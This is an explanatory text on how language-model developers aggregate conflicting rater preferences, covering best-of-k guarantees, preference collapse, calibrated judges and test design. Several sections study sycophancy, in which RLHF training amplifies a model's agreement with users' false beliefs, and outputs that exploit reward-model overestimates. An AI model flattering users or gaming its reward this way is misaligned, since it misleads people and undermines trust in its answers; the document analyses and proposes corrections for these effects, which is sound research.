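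The best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one response, 67% for two, 75% for three and 90% for nine. The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one response and try to make it the user's favourite. This game has an equilibrium in which they all draw from the same policy. No player has an advantage, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching to another response, so no response can beat k draws from that policy more often than this. No method can guarantee more, because every possible ranking of a long list of responses might be equally common among users. Any response that the system leaves out is then better than all k shown for 1/(k + 1) of the users.

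A policy that always gives the same response gains nothing from a larger k. The maximal lottery in the 55/45 example always gives A, so the 45% of users who prefer B never see it, however many responses they get. With one response, a policy that writes A and B equally often gives 50% of users their favourite, compared with 55% for always giving A. With two responses, it shows 75% of users their favourite, and with five, 97%. Cai and Zheng prove that for some populations, Nash learning can guarantee barely more than 50% for any k, although it is optimal for k = 1. Training a policy to do well with one response can therefore remove the variety that makes offering several useful.

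The guarantee compares the k responses with one rival at a time. Each user may prefer a different rival, so this is weaker than guaranteeing that 90% of users are satisfied. If there are 1,000 responses and every ranking is equally common, showing any nine responses meets the 90% guarantee, although fewer than 1% of users see their favourite. The developer also needs to know how many responses people will read. If a policy is designed for nine responses and the user reads only one, the general guarantee falls to 10%. Cai and Zheng ran no experiments with language models, and they point out that users may not want to inspect many responses. An automatic selector could choose for them, but it would have to predict each user's preference, which again requires data about that user.

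### One response that sets out several views

For some questions, the system can include the alternatives in a single response. If someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, the response can explain what residents, shopkeepers and disabled drivers might each say. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public regards as acceptable.

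One way to test such answers is to count how many of people's views they include. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the benchmark OvertonBench bases this count on human judgements, while PluralEval extracts opinions from crowd discussions, groups similar ones, and uses a language model to check which groups a response expresses. Coverage alone would reward an answer that listed every imaginable view, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds a second criterion, whether people support each view or consider it defensible. The result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them.

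Users may not feel well represented by a response that includes their view among several others. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which a language model estimates whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view. By that measure, a response that takes one side often scores higher than one that covers several. The paper changes the model's instructions so that it judges whether the response includes the user's perspective. Both measures are reasonable, but a developer has to decide which one matters before comparing scores.

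Offering several views works badly when the disagreement is about tone, because a response that contains both A and B still makes the 45% read the blunt criticism. Offering several views also misleads people if the question has a correct answer and one of the views is false.

### Asking the user a question

When a prompt is underspecified, the system can ask what the user meant. This is worthwhile if the better response benefits the user more than the interruption inconveniences them. Under the first of the two earlier utility tables for the poem, the best single response has an average utility of 0.945, and giving every user their favourite raises it to 1, so a question is worth asking if the interruption lowers average utility by less than 0.055. Under the second table, the average rises from 0.595 to 0.685, so the limit is 0.09.

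*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to classify them, but almost always answer such questions without seeking clarification. Claude models were the most likely to ask. Models may seldom ask because raters who compare finished answers have little reason to prefer a question. A simple compromise for the poem is to give B and offer a blunter version. That wouldn't work when the first answer could do harm.

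### Where personalisation should stop

A user-conditioned reward predicts what someone will choose, which may not be what helps them. If a poet always picks the response that praises their poem, the system will learn to stop mentioning its faults. On political questions, it could learn to agree with whatever the user already believes. Halpern and colleagues warn about such echo chambers and cite them as one reason to limit an ensemble to a few members, but they don't test whether the limit helps. The risk seems small for length or format and much larger for claims about the world. Offering several responses doesn't remove the risk, since the user can keep choosing the one that agrees with them.

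A user offered nine responses of 300 words each has to read 2,700 words to get one answer. Learned weights avoid that effort, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that these methods generally rely on persistent identifiers or logs of past interactions, which some people will not want to provide. New users have no such record, so frequent users get the best service. A person's preferences can also change with the task. Someone who wants blunt comments on a business plan may not want them on a poem about a dead parent.

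These methods are most limited when the response affects other people. If someone asks for instructions that could hurt a third party, the user's reward doesn't include the third party's interests. Offering both a refusal and the instructions still provides the instructions. Drawing a member of an ensemble at random is hardly safer. If a member that complies has 10% of the weight, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting the instructions. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be preferable when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer or a refusal often safer on highly contested issues, but they note that too many refusals make a system less useful and that apparently neutral answers can be biased in their framing.

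A developer can combine the two by first choosing a set S(x) of responses that are acceptable for any user, and personalising only within it:

ŷ(h) = argmax over y in S(x) of r(x, y, h).

For the poem, S(x) might contain both A and B, and the choice between them would depend on the user's taste. For a dangerous request, it might contain only refusals. Raters will also disagree about which responses belong in S(x), and because S(x) has to be the same for every user, the developer still needs a rule for resolving that disagreement across the whole group.

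## Training on the chosen rule and testing the result

A language model's behavior depends on how hard training or selection pushes toward high scores, as well as on the decision rule. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model with good properties does not necessarily produce a policy that shares them. Developers therefore have to test the final outputs with a test that suits their chosen target.

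### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

In the poem example, the fitted rewards are 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. The 0.53 gap between B and A corresponds to a predicted split of 63 to 37 in B's favor. The table shows how often each response appears after training with the usual penalty or after best-of-n sampling, assuming the base model writes all three equally often.

| Use of the rewards | A | B | C |
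|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Training, β = 2 | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| Training, β = 5 | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| Best-of-4 | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

Training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.53β), which is 1.7 when β is 1 and 14 when β is 5. Best-of-4 returns B if at least one of the four draws is B, which happens with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80.

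Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards and ignores the size of the gaps between them. In the earlier example of a linear reward model that reversed a unanimous preference, the two responses differed in reward by only 0.018. If a base model produced only those two responses, each half the time, training with β = 5 would raise the worse one's probability to 52%, while best-of-4 would raise it to 94%.

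Researchers call it preference collapse when the policy almost stops producing a response that a substantial minority prefers. This can happen even when the reward model predicts the raters' split perfectly. With A and B as the only candidates, the fitted reward gap is 0.20 in A's favour. If the base model is even between them and β = 1, the policy produces A 55% of the time, which matches the raters' split. The share rises to 73% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20. The match at β = 1 also depends on the base model. If the base model produced A 90% of the time, the trained policy would produce it 92% of the time.

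A developer who has decided that everyone should get B will be happy with a policy that produces it 93% of the time. Collapse does more damage if the developer planned to show each user several responses. With β = 5, only 29% of users who see five responses will find A among them, compared with 87% under the base model. Lowering β only partly solves this. At β = 1, the policy still produces A 33% of the time, but it also produces C 12% of the time, although every rater prefers B to C. With one score per response, training can't suppress C without also shifting the balance between A and B.

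### When high-reward responses share a bias

Optimisation also amplifies any feature that high-reward responses tend to share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens with sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Let p be the share of the base model's responses that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β · r) over those responses, m₀ the same average over responses that correct the user, and Z the average over all responses. Training changes the rate of agreement by

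p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. For example, if the base model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, training raises the rate to 29% with β = 1 and to 75% with β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues note that p · (1 − p) is close to zero when the base model is confident of the facts, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the problem. Their conclusion holds only when optimisation is weak. In the same example, a base rate of 1% rises to 1.6% with β = 1 but to 11% with β = 5.

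When β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. When β is large, rare responses with very high rewards matter more, and the effect can change direction. Suppose half of the base model's responses agree and half are corrections. Every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 10%, which are unusually tactful, have a reward of 2. With β = 1, the rate of agreement rises from 50% to 62%. With β = 5, it falls to 6% because most of the probability moves to the tactful corrections. Best-of-4 sampling from the base model raises the rate to 77%, and best-of-64 lowers it to 4%. A test at one optimization strength is therefore weak evidence about the effect at another strength.

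The bias in the rewards comes from the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average reward gap between agreeing responses and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Agreeing responses can therefore win more often than corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 85% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 15% are so fawning that they win only 5% of the time. Agreeing responses win 52% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower by about 0.1.

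Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They did not test this, but it matters for the per-user methods described earlier, which learn from that kind of feedback.

The experiments used prompts in which a user either asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, or challenges the model's answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and three public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. As n grew,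 best-of-n sampling from a different language model made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. After reinforcement learning, that language model was also more sycophantic than before.

The direction of these effects is convincing, because the researchers measured the reward gap on one model's responses and that gap predicted another model's behaviour. The 30–40% figure is less certain. The language model wrote the two sets of responses under different instructions, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement itself, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing isn't an error. The reward models were also far smaller than many that companies use, with at most 7 billion parameters.

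Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing response:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)).

This returns the rate of agreement to the base model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 brings the rate back to 20%. The correction only prevents an increase, so it does not lower the rate further. It also needs a reliable way to detect that the user's belief is false and that a response endorses it. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

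The formula works for any feature that a response either has or lacks, so a developer could also use it to counter preference collapse. In the poem example with β = 5, subtracting about 0.39 from the reward of every response that isn't blunt keeps A at one third. B gets nearly all of the rest, and C still disappears. But one third is only how often the base model happened to write A.

### Letting raters reject every response

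Best-of-n sampling has a further problem, which is that it always returns something. Bradley–Terry rewards have no meaningful zero, so the winner may be the least bad of several poor responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by adding a "none of these" option when they collect comparisons. They fix the reward of that option at 0, and the reward of any other response becomes

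r(x, y) = log P(choose y) − log P(choose none of these).

A positive reward means that raters choose the response more often than they reject everything on offer.

Under this definition, a response can count as acceptable even if many raters would reject it. Suppose the 45% who dislike harshness would rather have no comments than A, while everyone would accept B. If A is the only response on offer, its reward is log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, which is high enough to count as acceptable. A developer who wants 90% of raters to accept the output can require a reward of at least 2.2, which B meets and A does not. Ordinary comparisons between A and B don't show that the minority would rather have no comments than A.

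The threshold also has to rise with n. Every estimated reward contains some error, and choosing the highest of many estimates tends to select responses whose rewards are too high. Rho and Lee collected estimated rewards on prompts where the language model rarely wrote anything acceptable. Let F(t) be the share of those rewards at or below t. They set the threshold τ so that

F(τ)ⁿ = F(0),

which keeps the chance of approving a response on such prompts the same as with a single draw. Their threshold was 0.26 for four draws and 0.75 for 32.

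In their experiment, the system continued film reviews and aimed for positive sentiment. It approved 104 unacceptable responses when it drew one candidate and 210 when it drew 32, even though average quality improved. When it drew 16 candidates at a time and stopped only once one passed the threshold, it approved 63. The average true reward fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

The system rejected more acceptable responses after the change than those averages suggest. Rho and Lee report that 88.0% of approvals were correct before the change and 94.3% after it. Combined with the error counts, these rates imply that correct approvals fell from about 1,540 to about 1,040. Both figures exceed the 1,000 test prompts that the paper describes, so the absolute counts are doubtful. The experiment also used a very small language model and simulated the raters with a sentiment classifier and added noise.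 It supports the method for a quality that everyone defines the same way, but it doesn't test what happens when people disagree about what is acceptable.

### Training a model to predict the split

Several of the rules in earlier sections need an estimate of how raters divide on a new pair of responses. The obvious way to train such a model is to show it one rater's choice at a time and reward it for matching. This teaches the wrong thing. Suppose the model reports a probability p that a rater prefers A to B, and then draws its answer from that forecast. With a 55–45 split, it matches a random rater with probability

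0.55p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.10p.

This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty that raters prefer A.

A proper scoring rule avoids the problem, because its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise.

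| Forecast that a rater prefers A | Chance of matching a rater | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.248 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.37 | 0.487 | 0.280 |

The last row is the fitted Bradley–Terry model's forecast, which does worse on this pair than a forecast of 50% would. This is because the model can give each response only one score, not because of the logistic loss, which is a proper scoring rule. A preference model of the kind used in Nash learning, trained with the same loss, could output 0.55.

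*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The models wrote a short piece of reasoning and then assigned a probability to each option. One version was rewarded when an answer drawn from those probabilities was correct, and the other was rewarded according to the Brier score of the probabilities. Across four small models, the version rewarded for correct answers gave at least 99% confidence to between 60.6% and 68.5% of its wrong answers, compared with between 0.3% and 1.2% for the version trained with the Brier score.

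A developer could try to repair the first version afterwards by shrinking all its probabilities toward an even split, a method called temperature scaling. Gao and colleagues did this for every model, but the overconfident versions still ranked their answers poorly. If each system could decline the questions it was least sure of, the versions trained on Brier scores could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions while keeping errors to 20%. Training on Brier scores did not always improve accuracy. On a task of checking solutions to arithmetic problems, it made the smallest model rank its answers better but get 2.7 percentage points fewer right.

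These questions have correct answers, so the results are indirect evidence about contested responses. A perfect model would answer them correctly and with certainty under either kind of training, so the differences arise because the models are imperfect. When raters disagree, even a perfect model would learn different things from the two rewards, which in theory makes the case for proper scoring stronger.

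Gao and colleagues also trained one model on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how two sentences relate, using one person's label at a time. They compared applying a proper score to each of the model's attempts separately with applying it to the average of those attempts. The choice matters because a model that reasons before answering may give a different forecast each time. Suppose 55% of people choose A, and the model gives A a probability of 100% on half of its attempts and 10% on the other half. The average forecast is exactly right and has an expected Brier score of 0.248, but each single forecast has an expected score of 0.450, no better than always being certain of A. On ChaosNLI, scoring each attempt separately made the forecasts nearly identical and brought them closer to the real distribution of labels than scoring their average did. Developers who plan to ask a model only once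 should therefore train and test it on single attempts.

### Matching the test to the target

The most common test of a reward model is accuracy, meaning the share of pairs on which it scores the rater's preferred response higher. When raters split 55% to 45% between A and B, no fixed choice can match more than 55% of them. If 30% of a test set consists of pairs like this, and on the rest 95% of raters agree, the best possible accuracy is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 83%. A reward model that achieves 80% is then nearly as good as it could be, and much of its remaining error is due to disagreement among raters.

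Replacing individual judgements with a majority label makes the ceiling on measured accuracy harder to see but does not remove it. If three raters judge each pair and the population splits 55 to 45, the label matches the population's majority choice only 57.5% of the time. A model that always picked that choice would therefore appear wrong on about 42.5% of these pairs.

Measuring accuracy also favours one rule. Across the three pairs in the poem example, ranking the responses A, B, C matches 70% of judgements, and no ranking can do better. The Borda ranking B, A, C matches 66.7%. A developer who chose B because nobody ranks it last would get a lower accuracy score for that choice, so the test has to measure what the rule was meant to achieve.

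| What the developer wanted to get right | What to measure with new raters |
|---|---|
| A true label | Accuracy on items that experts have checked |
| The raters' split | Brier score against individual judgements |
| Majority support | Votes of a large panel between the output and each main alternative |
| Average win rate | Win rate against new draws from the stated pool |
| Average utility | Mean rating, if raters use the scale in a similar way |
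| Protection of the worst-served | Mean rating in the lowest-scoring group, or among the worst-served 5% |
| One user's preference | That user's choices on prompts left out of training |

### Automated judges that forecast disagreement

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often use a language model as a judge. These judges usually return a single verdict, which doesn't show whether human raters would split 55–45 or agree unanimously. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to output the probability that a person would prefer the second of two responses.

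They compared two ways of using the same number of labels. The first trained the model to output the observed share on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each. Its reward for a forecast p was one minus the Brier score, 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favours the second response and 0 otherwise. The second approach gave better results for both models, probably because it covered ten times as many pairs. The table compares the second approach with asking the original model for a probability.

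| | Gemma, original | Gemma, trained | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against the observed share | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.089 |
| Agreement with the majority | 77.7% | 87.1% | 67.2% | 85.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.185 | 0.102 |
| Same verdict after swapping the responses | 73.0% | 89.3% | 49.6% | 90.1% |

Calibration error measures how far the average forecast in each group of similar forecasts is from the actual share. It can mislead when reported alone. Suppose everyone prefers the first response on half of the pairs, and 10% do on the other half. A judge that always forecasts 55% has a calibration error of zero, although it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of pair. Its Brier score is 0.248, while a judge that forecast the true shares would score 0.045. For Gemma, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower calibration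 error than the new training, at 0.083, but a higher squared error.

The trained judges are better, but still too imprecise for close calls. Their mean squared error of 0.076 means a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Some of this comes from estimating the true share from only ten labels, but that adds at most 0.025 to the mean squared error, so the typical error is at least 22 points without it. The order of the responses also still affects the forecasts. A consistent judge's forecasts for the two orders would add up to 1, but the sums were off by about 0.10 on average, which is enough to turn a forecast of 55% into one of 45%.

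The judges learned from labels produced by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona each time. Li and colleagues used personas because most datasets have too few raters per item to estimate how they split. The personas may disagree in quite different ways than people do.

Li and colleagues ran one test on human judgements, using PandaLM, a benchmark in which three experts judged each pair. The trained Gemma model matched the experts' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, a much older model. They scored only the majority verdict, as is usual for that benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the model's forecasts match how people divide. They also report 46.6% accuracy on JudgeBench, whose items have verifiable answers, and conclude that the training does not harm performance on objective tasks. But they compare the trained model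 only with other models, not with the original Gemma, so the training might have reduced its accuracy.

Before relying on such a judge, a developer should compare its forecasts with a human panel's on the prompts that matter, separately for each group of raters. The judge should also be different from any model that supplied the system's training rewards. Training favors outputs whose quality the reward model overestimates, and the same model would overestimate them again in the test.

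### A test routine

1. **Recruit new raters, and have several judge each pair.** With 20 raters, the standard error of a 55% share is 11 percentage points, and with 100 it is 5. One rater per pair is enough only for an average over many pairs, such as a Brier score.
2. **Report agreed and contested pairs separately.** Some of the raters should sort the pairs and the others should score them. If the same judgements do both jobs, chance agreement will affect the results. With five raters, about 7% of pairs with a true 55–45 split will look unanimous.
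3. **Give scores for each group of raters.** An overall average would hide the fact that the 55% who get their favourite when the system always chooses A all belong to one group.
4. **Let raters declare a tie, and count it as half a vote for each response,** as Halpern and colleagues suggest. The share of ties needs its own line in the results. If 10% of raters prefer A and the other 90% see no difference, A's score is 0.55, the same as when 55% prefer A and 45% prefer B.
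5. **Retrain on a changed sample of comparisons,** as in the earlier checklist, and report how often the system's most frequent output changes, both overall and on contested pairs.
6. **Repeat the tests at every strength of optimisation that might go into use.** This means each value of β or n, since a bias that is harmless at one strength can dominate at another, or even reverse.

Recruiting raters in two stages can reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose a test set has 500 pairs, and raters split 55–45 on 150 of them and 95–5 on the rest. Having 25 people judge every pair takes 12,500 judgements. If five people judge every pair first, and 20 more judge only the pairs on which those five disagree, the total is about 6,900. On average, the second stage includes 140 of the 150 contested pairs and about 80 of the others.
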